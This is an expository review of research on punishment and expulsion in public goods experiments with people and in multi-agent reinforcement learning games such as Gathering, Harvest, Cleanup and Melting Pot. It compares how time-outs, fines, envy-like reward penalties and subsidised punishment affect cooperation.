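In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let groups of sixteen vote after each round on whom to expel for the rest of the game. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues ran a harsher version with groups of six, in which expelled players could no longer play in any group.

| | Groups of sixteen | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|
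| Rounds | 15 | 10 |
| Return to each member per token contributed | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Votes needed to expel someone | Half the current members | Three, or fewer once the group falls below five |
| Price of voting to expel | 0.25 tokens, only if the vote succeeds | None |
| After expulsion | 5 tokens a round, in a separate group of expelled players | 10 tokens a round, no further decisions |
| Contributions without expulsion | 67% in round 1, 8% in round 15 | Sharp decline after the first few rounds |
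| Contributions with expulsion | 83% in round 1, about 98% by round 12 | Above 80% among remaining players after the first few rounds |

In both games, each member's return per token is fixed whatever the group size. Exclusion is more attractive in evolutionary models where members divide the pool, because expelling a free rider leaves more for the rest.

Suppose four members of a six-person group contribute all 10 of their tokens and two contribute nothing. Each contributor earns 24 tokens and each free rider earns 34. Expelling both free riders leaves the contributors' earnings unchanged and cuts each free rider's to 10, so the group loses 48 tokens a round. The group can gain from expulsion only if the threat of it makes people contribute more than they otherwise would.

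Expelling a player could also cost a voter more in lost contributions than the voting fee. In most expulsions in the sixteen-person game, the expelled player had contributed something that round, about 6 tokens on average. If the player had kept contributing that much, each remaining member would have received 1.2 tokens more in every later round, nearly five times the voting fee. Cinyabuguma and colleagues designed the game so that nobody would vote to expel if all players cared only about their own earnings and knew this about one another. Yet in nearly every play of the game, the group expelled between one and four people.

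Groups expelled only their lowest contributor, sometimes together with a next-lowest contributor. A few people voted against high contributors, but a vote had no direct effect unless half the group agreed. In a fining game, one spiteful player can punish a high contributor without anyone else's agreement.

Votes also worked as warnings when there were too few to expel a player. Players who received them tended to contribute more in the next round, and the increase was larger when the group had expelled somebody else. Average earnings were higher in each of the twelve plays with expulsion than in any of the four plays without it, even when the average included the people who had been expelled.

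In the six-person experiment, groups expelled far more of their members, 33 out of 96. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues therefore also calculated contributions as a share of what six players could have given, counting expelled players' contributions as zero. The result was still about 70 per cent. Their evidence on earnings is weaker, because the improvement in net earnings reached only the 7 per cent significance level when they compared whole-game group averages. In the published version, *Ostracism and the provision of a public good* (2010), they report a positive net effect on earnings and significantly higher contributions in all but the first and last rounds.

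The end of the game gives the clearest evidence of deterrence. The sixteen-person groups held no vote after round 15, and contributions dropped sharply in that round. Cinyabuguma and colleagues conclude that fear of expulsion had kept contributions high, and suggest that the threat had also stopped players from learning to trust one another. Contributions fall much less sharply at the end of games where players sustain cooperation by talking.

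Temporary exclusion is closer to the time-out beam, and it can also work. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues describe an experiment by Masclet (2003) in which each period had a production phase followed by a social phase. A single vote excluded someone from that period's social phase, and contributions in the production phase rose whether or not voting cost anything. Solda and Villeval (2018), in *Exclusion and Reintegration in a Social Dilemma*, found that cooperation after readmission depends on how long the exclusion lasted and on what people think the others intended by it.

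Comparing fines with expulsion across these experiments is risky because group size, the return on contributions and the number of people needed to impose a sanction all differ. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* tested both sanctions in one 15-round game. Players could vote to expel others only after round 5, and in one version they also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained. The threat of punishment raised contributions before the second vote. This suggests that the two sanctions can complement each other, but it doesn't show which works better alone.

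### What carries over to artificial learners

People in these experiments respond to a sanction before they have experienced it. In the sixteen-person game, newcomers contributed 87 per cent of their tokens in the first round if they knew expulsion was possible and 67 per cent if it was not. They had read the instructions and could imagine being voted out. An independent learner starts without that understanding, so it learns to avoid a sanction only by being sanctioned, probably many times, and learns nothing from a threat that nobody carries out.

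People's motive to punish doesn't carry over to learners either. Fehr and Gaechter attribute costly punishment to negative emotions towards defectors, and explaining costly votes to expel also requires some motive beyond earnings. An independent learner feels no anger at a free rider, though its designer can add a substitute, such as a penalty for earning less than others. Without one, the selfish prediction that fails for people may well hold for the learner. The lack of anger might also make a learner less prone to revenge, though it could still retaliate if doing so earned it more reward.

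An unexplained fine is probably even more ambiguous to a learning agent than to a person. The people in the foraging game knew that another person had chosen to fine them, and still did not slow down. A learning agent receives only a drop in reward, which it attributes to whatever it was doing at that moment. If others fine it for overharvesting while it happens to be turning left, it may learn to turn left less often. It would need many fines, consistently aimed at overharvesting, to learn which behavior was being fined.

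Long play may also help learners less than it helps people. Human groups save money in later rounds because they rarely need to carry out the threat of punishment. Learners that choose some actions at random keep defecting and firing by accident, so they continue to lose some reward throughout training. The accuracy of human expulsion also depended on requiring half of a sixteen-person group to agree before anyone was removed, whereas an agent can fire the time-out beam without anyone's consent.

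## Simulations in which agents can remove one another from play

In the foraging game of Janssen and colleagues, people could fine one another, but the fines did little good. When Perolat and colleagues built a similar game for learning agents, they replaced the fine with the time-out beam. They argue that this is more realistic because a time-out acts within the game, while a fine only changes the score. Selfish learners learn to use such beams, since a rival that is out of play can't take apples. Whether the group gains depends heavily on how fast the apples regrow and whether the map has places one agent can defend.

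### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues studied a two-agent game called Gathering. The agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they eat, and an eaten apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. Either agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and a second hit removes the target for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points when a target is removed. Each agent has its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-values described earlier.

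In Gathering, apples grow back on schedule no matter how many the agents eat, so agents can't overharvest and there is no offence to punish. Researchers can use the game to study when a selfish learner starts using a removal beam, but not whether removal protects a shared resource. Leibo and colleagues therefore count frequent firing as defection and leaving the rival alone as cooperation. They measured aggression as the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play.

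After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

How much an agent gains by removing a rival depends on how long the rival is gone and how fast apples regrow. Suppose one apple regrows every ten steps and two agents share the apples equally, so each gets 0.05 apples a step. If one agent shoots the other and removes it for 100 steps, the shooter gets 10 apples in that time instead of 5. A 10-step removal gains it only half an apple, which may be less than it loses while aiming. If apples regrow faster than one agent can eat them, the rival's absence adds nothing.

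Leibo and colleagues describe the removal time as the cost of conflict, and their agents fought more when it was longer. A longer removal is worse for the target, but it also gives the agent that fires more time to collect apples without that rival. A designer who lengthens the time-out to make it a stronger deterrent therefore also gives agents more reason to attack peaceful neighbours. Larger fines do not have this side effect, because they do not give the punisher access to more apples.

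The gain from removing a rival arrives gradually, so its value depends on how much the agent values later reward. In the example, the 5 extra apples are worth about 3.2 to an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.5 to one with a discount factor of 0.9. Agents with higher discount factors did fire more. But when apples were so plentiful that one agent could not keep up with them, even agents with high discount factors left each other alone.

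Agents with larger neural networks also fired more in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain that an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but hitting a moving target is a harder skill that needs a larger network. Giving the agents a larger store of past experience to learn from made them fire less, probably because it helped them more with dodging than with aiming.

To classify this game, Leibo and colleagues trained peaceful agents with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive agents with scarce apples and long removals, then played the two types against each other and recorded the scores. Most of the settings that were social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An aggressive agent does well against a peaceful one because it gets the apples to itself. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, unlike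 a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one.

In the settings where resources were scarce, the agents did not deter each other from firing, though in principle each could have done so by shooting back. Both had the beam throughout training and ended up using it heavily.

### The commons game

In the game that Perolat and colleagues built, agents share a supply of apples that they can use up. An eaten apple regrows only if other apples remain within two squares of it. The chance of regrowth per step is 1 per cent with one or two apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with more. If agents eat every apple in an area, none grow back there until the next episode. Twelve agents share the map, and a single hit removes an agent from play for 25 steps.

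An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest almost perfectly, leaving enough apples to keep the supply going. Agents can therefore learn restraint, and the failures below arise because a restrained agent in a group leaves apples for others to take.

Training in a group went through three phases.

In the first phase, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents began by moving at random and eating any apples they came across. Apples remained plentiful, and the group's total reward was close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense clusters of apples. They also stopped firing the beam, since it didn't benefit them while apples were easy to find.

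The second phase, tragedy, began at around episode 900. By then the agents harvested so efficiently that the apples had no time to regrow. They typically stripped the whole map about halfway through an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

The group recovered from around episode 1,500, in the phase called maturity. Agents learned that removing a neighbour saved the apples it would have eaten. At first they fired only when apples were extremely scarce, but they gradually learned to fire when apples were more plentiful. As removals increased, total reward and sustainability rose until both slightly exceeded their levels before the tragedy, and apples lasted the whole episode.

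Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to having fewer agents in play. With enough hits, too few agents remain to eat apples faster than the apples regrow. To bring the average number in play down from twelve to nine, for instance, each agent would need to land about one hit every hundred steps, or about 120 hits in total over a 1,000-step episode.

On this account, the recovery came from incapacitation, and no agent had to learn restraint. Perolat and colleagues rightly put "solved" in quotation marks when they write that the agents solved the tragedy this way, because the group ended up only slightly better off than when every agent moved at random. The beam therefore mostly repaired damage that the agents' own learning had caused.

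Groups of agents trained in the same game without the beam finished with much lower sustainability and often ran out of apples before the episode ended. This is good evidence that the beam caused the recovery and that longer training alone would not have. It doesn't show whether being hit also taught some agents to harvest less, which would take a separate test to distinguish deterrence from incapacitation.

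### A single armed agent

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It learned to hold a territory: it stayed within a smaller part of the map than the others did, removed agents that entered, and harvested sustainably inside. It also collected more apples than the unarmed agents did. The other eleven overharvested the rest of the map, which made up most of the area, and generally stripped it of apples.

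The armed agent had the same incentives as the agent that played alone. Any apple it left was still there to eat later, along with any others that grew nearby, so it benefited from leaving some. Perolat and colleagues compare this to private ownership and to fisheries where people have divided the water into territories.

Removal preserved the resource here by keeping harvesters out of one territory, whereas in the recovery with twelve armed agents it reduced their number across the whole map. The agent inside the territory learned restraint, but the benefit did not extend beyond it. The armed agent had no reason to protect apples it would never eat, so giving one agent the power to remove others did not lead it to police harvesting for the group.

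### Walls and inequality

If holding territory is what makes restraint pay, agents should do it more where the map makes defence easy. Perolat and colleagues tested this with twelve agents that could all fire, on four maps:

| Map | Unequal rewards? | Did the early leader stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Walled regions with one entrance each | Yes | For a while |
| One entrance each, with denser apples in one region | Yes | Yes, the others never caught up |
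| Walled regions with extra entrances | Little | No |
| No interior walls | Little | No |

An agent can guard one entrance by firing down it, but it can't watch three at once. On the maps where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn this took most of the rewards for a long time. On the map with equal regions, the others eventually learned to do the same. On the map with one rich region, its owner kept its lead because apples grow back faster where they are closer together, and the others had only poorer regions left to claim.

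All the agents had the same abilities and the same beam. The inequality came from the map's layout and luck in who learned first. The group's total harvest would not show this inequality, since a few owners with large harvests can produce the same total as twelve agents with moderate ones.

### Why agents fire too much

Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for the choice between a policy that uses the beam and one that doesn't. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by using the beam, however many others used it. Using the beam was therefore the dominant choice, and the only equilibrium was for all twelve agents to use it. But average reward across the group was highest when five agents used the beam and seven did not.

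This is the reverse of the second-order free-rider problem. Every agent wants to use the sanction, so there is too much of it.

Removal in the commons game also differs from exclusion in a public goods game, which creates a volunteer's dilemma because one exclusion is enough for everybody. In the commons game, another rival is always nearby, and the agent that removes a rival is usually best placed to eat the apples that rival leaves behind. Each shot has a private payoff, so firing stays worthwhile even when others are already firing.

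The diagrams also show how one agent's choice affects the others. After 500 episodes, when apples were still plentiful, every agent lost reward if one of the others gave up the beam, probably because the beam reduces competition for everyone. After 3,000 episodes, if more than five agents already had no beam, another agent giving it up helped those that still used it, because they had one fewer opponent that could remove them. It hurt the agents without beams, which faced the same attackers or slightly fewer, but also one more full-time harvester.

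A group that could limit the number of beams to five would therefore do better than one in which everybody fires. But no agent would volunteer to be one of the seven without a beam, because giving it up lowers the agent's own reward. The diagram leaves out an option the group would presumably prefer, in which all twelve harvest slowly and nobody fires.

### Removal in Melting Pot

Later researchers built removal into standard test suites, which makes it possible to see how other learning algorithms fare. The best known is Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed to test how agents cope with unfamiliar partners. Agents in several of the games can "zap" one another, but the effect varies:

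| Game | Players | What a zap does |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 16 | Removes the target temporarily |
| Clean Up | 7 | Removes the target for 50 steps |
| Territory | 9 | Removes the target until the episode ends and cancels its claims to land |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Freezes and marks the target for a first hit; a second hit within 50 steps removes it for 25 steps and costs it 10 points |

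These sanctions differ greatly in severity. An agent with a steady income and a discount factor of 0.99 loses about 22 per cent of its discounted future income if it is out of play for 25 steps, about 40 per cent if it is out for 50, and all of it if it is removed permanently. In Allelopathic Harvest, a game about planting and eating berries, a second hit removes the target and fines it 10 points, but the agent that fires loses no points for doing so. Agents that act at random in that game average about −18 points because their stray shots keep triggering the fine.

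The next table shows the average reward per agent after training. "Selfish" agents learned from their own reward, and "sharing" agents learned from the group's average reward. The ranges cover three learning algorithms.

| Game | Random play | Selfish | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, open map | 30 | 16 | 51–66 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with one entrance | 0.3 | 51–99 | 17–28 |
| Commons Harvest, rooms with two entrances | 0.2 | 19–21 | 20–45 |
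| Clean Up | 0.1 | 0 | 37–189 |
| Territory, open map | 5 | 61–77 | 20–59 |
| Territory, separate rooms | 10 | 54–236 | 112–233 |

On the open map, selfish agents with a removal beam collected about half as many apples as agents that moved at random. This looks like the tragedy phase of the commons game without the recovery that followed. Too little training can't be the reason, since each agent trained for a billion steps, or about a million episodes, and the recovery in the commons game began after about 1,500 episodes. In the Melting Pot paper, Leibo and colleagues write that they already knew selfish agents would cause a tragedy on an open map. They cite the commons game as part of the evidence, although agents in that game recovered from the tragedy in its third phase.

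The most plausible explanation is the rate at which apples regrow. Commons Harvest uses the same kind of rule as the commons game, with much lower chances:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step, commons game | Chance of regrowth per step, Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 2.5% |

A time-out in the commons game lasts 25 steps. In that time, an eaten apple with one other apple nearby has a 22 per cent chance of growing back under that game's older rule and a 2.5 per cent chance under the newer rule in Commons Harvest. Removing a few harvesters for a short time therefore gives the apples a real chance to recover in the commons game but barely helps in Commons Harvest. The two games also differ in the number of agents, the layout of the apples and the learning algorithms, so regrowth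 may not be the only reason for the different results. Still, letting agents remove one another does not always lead to the recovery seen in the commons game.

### Rooms that one agent can defend

Selfish agents collected three to six times as many apples in rooms with one entrance as on the open map. Leibo and colleagues explain that an agent inside a room learns to zap invaders as they come down the corridor. Once it can count on keeping the room, it has a reason to leave apples to regrow. The single armed agent also defended a territory, but here every agent has a beam and the walls provide the advantage.

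Selfish agents also did far better in these rooms than agents trained on the group's average reward, which is unusual for a social dilemma. An agent that shares its reward equally has less to gain from keeping others out of its room. Averaging the reward over sixteen agents also makes it harder for each to learn which of its actions helped.

The averages may hide a lot of inequality, as they would on the walled maps of the commons game. One sign of this is that the average reward for the three algorithms fell from 51, 53 and 99 to 29, 30 and 79 when all sixteen players were copies of a single trained agent. One would expect this drop if agents had settled into different roles during training, with some holding rooms and others not.

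When rooms had two entrances, and so needed two agents to guard them, selfish agents averaged 19 to 21 apples, barely more than on the open map. Defending such a room requires each agent to leave one entrance to its partner and trust the partner not to eat everything. Leibo and colleagues knew from earlier work that agents had difficulty learning this. To create suitable partners for the test, they had to train some agents with a penalty for crossing the middle of the room, so that each would stay on its own side, guarding its own entrance.

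In the game Clean Up, selfish agents earned nothing. Apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Removing a free rider does not clean the river, and without apples an agent gains nothing by removing a rival. An agent could in theory use removal to drive others towards the river, but the selfish learners evidently did not manage this.

Removal is harshest in the Territory games, where a removed player earns nothing more, but selfish agents did reasonably well in them. Players claim pieces of land, which start to yield points after 100 steps. A player earns about 9 points from a piece claimed at the start and held for the whole episode. Zapping land twice destroys it permanently, so fighting is wasteful. When players started in separate rooms, two of the algorithms averaged 236 and 220 points, equivalent to each player holding about 25 pieces throughout. The third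 averaged only 54. Early fighting is one possible cause, since a player removed at step 100 finishes with almost no points.

The two high scores may not mean that a severe threat deterred the players. Players in separate rooms have little reason to leave them even without a threat, and Leibo and colleagues did not train agents in the same rooms without the zap. On the open map, where neighbours come into contact from the start, the averages were much lower.

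### Do agents learn to police?

Melting Pot also directly tests whether agents remove players who overharvest. In the test, two outsiders join fourteen trained agents on the open map of Commons Harvest. The outsiders zap often and strip patches of apples. Leibo and colleagues say the right response is to harvest sustainably and zap the outsiders whenever they come too close to a patch.

None of the agents did this well. Selfish agents earned 16 apples each, the same as without the outsiders, because they had already been stripping the map. Among agents trained on shared reward, the average fell from between 51 and 66 apples to between 16 and 25 with two outsiders, and to between 5 and 13 with six. Two overharvesting outsiders among sixteen agents were enough to undo most of the cooperation, even though the other fourteen all had a beam.

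This test is limited because the agents that shared reward had trained only with one another. They had never met anyone worth policing and could not learn during the test. However, Leibo and colleagues also trained selfish agents directly against the outsiders, for up to a billion steps. Those agents could have learned that removing the outsiders would save the apples, but they also earned 16 apples each.

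An independent learner has little to gain from policing here. If it removes an overharvester from a patch and then leaves the apples to regrow, any other agent can eat them. It does better to eat the apples itself after the removal, which leaves the patch just as bare.

### SocialJax

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent suite, based mainly on an updated version of Melting Pot, that runs the same kinds of games on graphics processors. Training is at least 50 times faster. The Commons Harvest maps have seven agents and the same slow regrowth as in Melting Pot. A zap sends its target back to a starting point.

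Guo and colleagues trained agents with independent PPO, a method that adjusts an agent's policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. They varied how much of its reward each agent passed to the others. In the table, a weight of 0.25 means an agent gains a quarter as much from another agent's apple as from its own.

| Map | Own reward only | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Fully shared reward |
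|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 420 |
| Rooms with one entrance | 71 | 191 | 311 | 338 |
| Rooms with two entrances | 69 | 136 | 292 | 342 |

In every setting, selfish agents earned about a fifth or less of what agents earned when they fully shared reward. Selfish agents finished with fewer than two apples left on the map, compared with 18 to 24 for agents that fully shared reward. In Clean Up, selfish agents again earned nothing.

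Most surprisingly, rooms with one entrance hardly helped selfish agents, even though such rooms had multiplied their harvest in Melting Pot. This may be partly because of how the zap works. If a target returns to play quickly, a hit delays it by little more than the walk back, and a guard has to keep firing at the same intruders. There are also only two rooms for seven agents. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation on these maps by the apples that remain, not by how often agents fire, which doesn't show whether guards failed to keep others out or never appeared.

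The walls mattered once agents gave some weight to each other's reward. At a weight of 0.25, returns nearly tripled in rooms with one entrance and doubled in rooms with two, but barely changed on the open map. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is harder when space is undivided. With fully shared reward, the order reversed and the open map gave the highest return, perhaps because walls only obstruct agents with no reason to keep one another out.

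Guo and colleagues tested how a few selfish agents affect a cooperative group by mixing agents trained on their own reward with agents trained on shared reward. On the open map, a single selfish agent caused severe losses for everyone else because it ate the last apple in each patch. The cooperative agents could have zapped it, but they had learned to hold back from eating when apples ran low, which left more for the selfish agent. In rooms with one entrance, only multiple selfish agents did the same damage, because an agent that had stripped one room had to find its way into the other.

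## Simulations in which agents can fine one another

An agent that fines a rival benefits only if the rival then changes its behaviour, whereas an agent that removes a rival from an orchard can eat the apples the rival leaves behind. In the main simulations that tested fines, selfish learners did not sustain cooperation with fines alone. Fines worked when researchers changed the agents' rewards so that fining benefited the agent imposing the fine, or wrote fining into the rules of the game.

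### Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes and colleagues placed five agents in each of two games and gave every agent the beam that takes 50 points from its target and 1 from its user. The user loses its point only if the beam hits. Each apple is worth 1 point.

Harvest is a commons much like the one in which Perolat and colleagues' agents fired time-out beams. An eaten apple has a 0.5 per cent chance of growing back at each step if one other apple remains within two squares, 2 per cent if two remain, and 5 per cent if three or more do. If none remain, that spot stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends.

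Cleanup is an earlier version of the Clean Up game in Melting Pot. Apples grow in a field, and waste collects in a river some distance away. At each step, new waste has a 50 per cent chance of appearing, until waste covers 40 per cent of the river. Apples grow more slowly as the waste builds up, and at 40 per cent they stop growing. Each episode starts just past that point, so nobody can earn anything until somebody cleans. An agent that cleans earns nothing for doing so and misses the apples that others are eating.

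The agents learned by an actor-critic method. One part of each agent's neural network, the actor, chooses actions, and another part, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that brings more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely to repeat one that brings less.

Selfish agents did badly in both games even though they could fine one another heavily at little loss to themselves. The punisher loses a point immediately, while the benefit of any change in the target's behavior comes later and goes to all five agents.

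### A penalty for unequal earnings

Hughes and colleagues then changed the reward that the agents learned from. They borrowed a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, in which people dislike earning less than others and also, usually to a lesser degree, dislike earning more. Agent i learns from the adjusted reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

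The first term, rᵢ, is what the agent earned from the game at that step, after any fines. The second is a penalty for being behind, equal to α times the average amount by which the other agents are ahead, counting zero for those that are not. The third is the matching penalty for being ahead, with weight β. Hughes and colleagues describe the two penalties as simplified models of envy and guilt. They got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

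The quantities eᵢ and eⱼ are running totals of recent reward. Agents eat at different moments, so a comparison of single steps would make whichever agent had just eaten an apple look rich. Each running total follows

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. If γλ were 0.95, an apple would count for 1 when the agent ate it, 0.95 a step later and about 0.6 after ten steps. Added up over all later steps, it would count for 20. A β of 0.05 is therefore larger than it looks. An agent that was ahead of everyone would lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 point to guilt for each apple, which is all the apple is worth.

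Hughes and colleagues let every agent see every other agent's running total, but real agents often could not see this. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tested agents that see only part of the map and have to estimate what others earn. Its inequity-averse agents earned nothing in Clean Up if their networks had no memory. With memory, they produced about 400 apples, while some other learners in the same tests produced well over 1,000. In Commons Harvest they did no better than selfish agents. The paper traces the problem to a forecast of the other agent's future reward. This forecast was unreliable for parts of the map that the agent knew only from elsewhere, so the agents reacted to gaps in earnings that did not exist.

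### One envious agent in Harvest

Because of envy, an agent can gain immediately from fining a neighbour, even if the neighbour never changes its behaviour. Suppose an agent has a running total of 4, one neighbour has 14 and the other three have 4 each. The envy penalty is 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points at every step. Fining the neighbour cuts its total to −36 and removes that penalty. The agent loses 1 point by issuing the fine, which puts it 1 point behind each of the other three neighbours and adds an envy penalty of 3.75. Its adjusted reward for the step is −4.75 instead of −12.5.

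In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to make the group's harvesting sustainable. The envious agent fined overharvesters, and the group ate more apples over the episode than selfish groups did. A fine leaves its target in play, so the improvement cannot have come from incapacitation. Guilt helped much less in this game, even when all five agents had it.

The fines took away a lot of reward, and Hughes and colleagues call the outcome "grossly inefficient". Even after fines, the group earned more total reward than a selfish group, though its lead in apples eaten was much larger.

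Part of the waste may arise because an envious agent envies anyone who has earned more, however they earned it. Hughes and colleagues showed this in a game where two agents are in separate rooms and one room starts with twice as many apples. The poorer agent can press a button that destroys all the apples the richer agent has not yet collected. Unlike selfish agents, envious agents pressed it, although they got no apples by doing so and the richer agent had done nothing wrong. In a commons, an envious agent may likewise fine a neighbour that earned more by tending a rich patch carefully.

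In Harvest, overharvesters are usually the agents that have just earned the most, so envious agents mostly fine the right targets. They also fine them at the right time. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, the benefit disappeared. An agent whose envy is delayed has no reason to fine a neighbour that is stripping a patch. By the time it does fine the neighbour, the neighbour may be doing something harmless, and the fine discourages that instead.

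Inequity aversion did less well in a later test in Harvest. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), total reward rose quickly, peaked, and then settled at a significantly lower level, both in groups of inequity-averse agents and in groups without social preferences. This pattern resembles the tragedy phase of Perolat and colleagues' commons game. The result suggests that the success of a single envious agent depends on details of the set-up.

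### Why fines did not get the river cleaned

Envy had no positive effect in Cleanup, where the agents had the same beam. The results differ because a fined agent has different ways to avoid the next fine in each game.

In Harvest, an agent that loses 50 points while eating the last apples in a patch becomes less likely to eat them next time. Nearly anything else it might do there is an improvement, such as waiting, walking away or eating where apples are dense, so the agent only has to stop eating the last apples to show restraint.

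An agent fined for eating apples in Cleanup can respond by waiting, walking away or eating somewhere else, none of which removes waste. To contribute, it has to go to the river, face the waste and fire a separate cleaning beam many times. Being fined in the field doesn't teach it how to do this. Hughes and colleagues grant that punishment may push agents to try new things, but point out that it "does not directly increase the attractiveness of waste cleaning". Punishing also conflicts with contributing, since an agent fining free riders in the field is not cleaning the river.

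Guilt worked well in Cleanup. An agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning makes more apples for them to eat. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group earned a large total reward without losing any of it to fines. But this worked only when nearly every agent had the guilt term. Hughes and colleagues describe guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because selfish agents can eat the apples without helping to clean.

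They also give a mathematical argument for the pattern. Suppose that in the short term a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, with d > c, and that x of N agents cooperate. The average is then d − (d − c)x/N. If a defector feels guilt, with weight g, about being above this average, its payoff falls to

d − g(d − c)x/N

This is less than c when x/N is greater than 1/g. If g is 2, for instance, an agent does better by cooperating once more than half the group already cooperates. Guilt therefore works only if the group starts with several cooperators. According to Hughes and colleagues, early learning produces such a group in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

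Envy works from the other end. A cooperator is below the average by (d − c)(1 − x/N), and the more defectors there are, the larger this gap is and the more fining it provokes. If the resulting envy and fines cost a cooperator h times the gap and a defector H times the gap, cooperating pays as long as

1 − x/N > 1 / (H − h)

When H − h is 4, agents are better off cooperating as long as more than a quarter of the group defects, so the group settles with about three-quarters cooperating. By this argument, fines driven by envy can increase cooperation in a group that has begun by defecting, as in Harvest, but they don't produce full cooperation.

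The argument assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might. In Harvest, staying away from an agent that fines may itself mean harvesting less. Agents that fine also have a reason not to fine one another, because the target might fine them back.

### Paying agents to fine defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, used a much simpler game in which they could set exactly what a punisher gained or lost. Five agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs described earlier. Each agent gets a partner for ten rounds and decides after every round whether to fine another agent. Each agent has a separate deep Q-network for each type of decision. Training lasts 2,000 episodes, and they repeated each experiment 20 times.

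A fine takes 3 points from the target and 10 from the punisher. If the target has just defected, the game gives the punisher some points in return. Dasgupta and Musolesi compared a reward of 7 points, which leaves the punisher with a net loss, and a reward of 12, which leaves it with a net gain.

| | Punisher's net gain | Target's loss | Change in group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fining a defector, payment of 7 | −3 | 3 | −6 |
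| Fining a defector, payment of 12 | +2 | 3 | −1 |
| Fining a cooperator | −10 | 3 | −13 |

With the payment of 7, no population learned to punish, and every population ended up defecting. With the payment of 12, every population learned to cooperate. The target lost the same 3 points in both cases, so the fine was an equally strong deterrent, and the outcomes differed because of whether agents would impose it.

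Agents in some of these populations also had public reputations, which others could use to choose partners. An agent's reputation rose by 1 when it cooperated and by 2 when it fined a defector. It fell by 1 when the agent defected and by 3 when it fined a cooperator. In theory, reputations could solve the second-order free-rider problem, because an agent with a good reputation may attract more and better partners, but they did not when the punisher lost 3 points for fining a defector. The agents apparently did not connect that certain loss with a possible gain in a later episode.

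Reputation without punishment did not lead to cooperation either. In the preprint of the same study, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) removed both fines and partner choice but let agents see each other's reputations and previous moves. All the agents ended up defecting.

The successful version subsidises punishment, so it does not show that selfish agents will give up reward to fine others. The game also identifies the defectors for the agents, because it rewards only fines that hit defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi acknowledge that the environment defines which punishment is just and that a more realistic model would let agents develop their own norms.

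### Fines from partners and from outsiders

With the profitable payment in place, Dasgupta and Musolesi compared direct punishment, where the two players may fine each other, with third-party punishment, where the simulation picks two uninvolved agents at random after each game and each decides whether to fine one of the players. Some populations had both kinds of punishment.

| | Speed of learning to cooperate | Final cooperation | Final total reward |
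|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Slow | Lowest | Second highest |
| Direct, with partner choice | Slow | Slightly higher | Highest |
| Third-party, with or without partner choice | Fast | Higher than direct | Lower than direct |
| Both, with or without partner choice | Fastest | Highest | Lowest |

Under direct punishment, agents at first fined cooperators often. Defecting gains a player 1 point whatever its partner does, and a fine takes 3. A selfish player does better to cooperate only if defecting raises its chance of a fine by more than one-third. If agents fine cooperators as often as defectors, the fines lower everyone's score without deterring defection.

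After about 140 episodes, agents began to learn that fining defectors was profitable and that fining cooperators was not. Defectors were very common, so the agents had many chances to learn this. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. As defectors became rare, so did profitable fines, and by episode 475 these populations fined less than any of the others.

The drop in fining saved points, but some agents kept defecting. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's preprint, about 10 per cent of the population remained defectors under direct punishment with partner choice. Where agents could not choose partners, small cycles appeared after episode 750, in which defection gradually rose, fines became more common, and defection fell again.

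Third-party punishers fined more accurately at first, and cooperation spread early. Because of this, they had few defectors to practise on, and they never entirely stopped fining cooperators. Each such mistake reduces the group's total reward by 13 points, more than twice the 6 points that two cooperating partners earn in a round. Populations with both kinds of punishment had twice as many opportunities to make the mistake, so they earned the least reward even though they cooperated the most.

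Dasgupta and Musolesi conclude that direct punishment with partner choice is best for the group. They count the 12 points a punisher receives for fining a defector as part of the group's income. If those points came out of the group's own earnings, each fine on a defector would lower the group's total by 13 points instead of 1.

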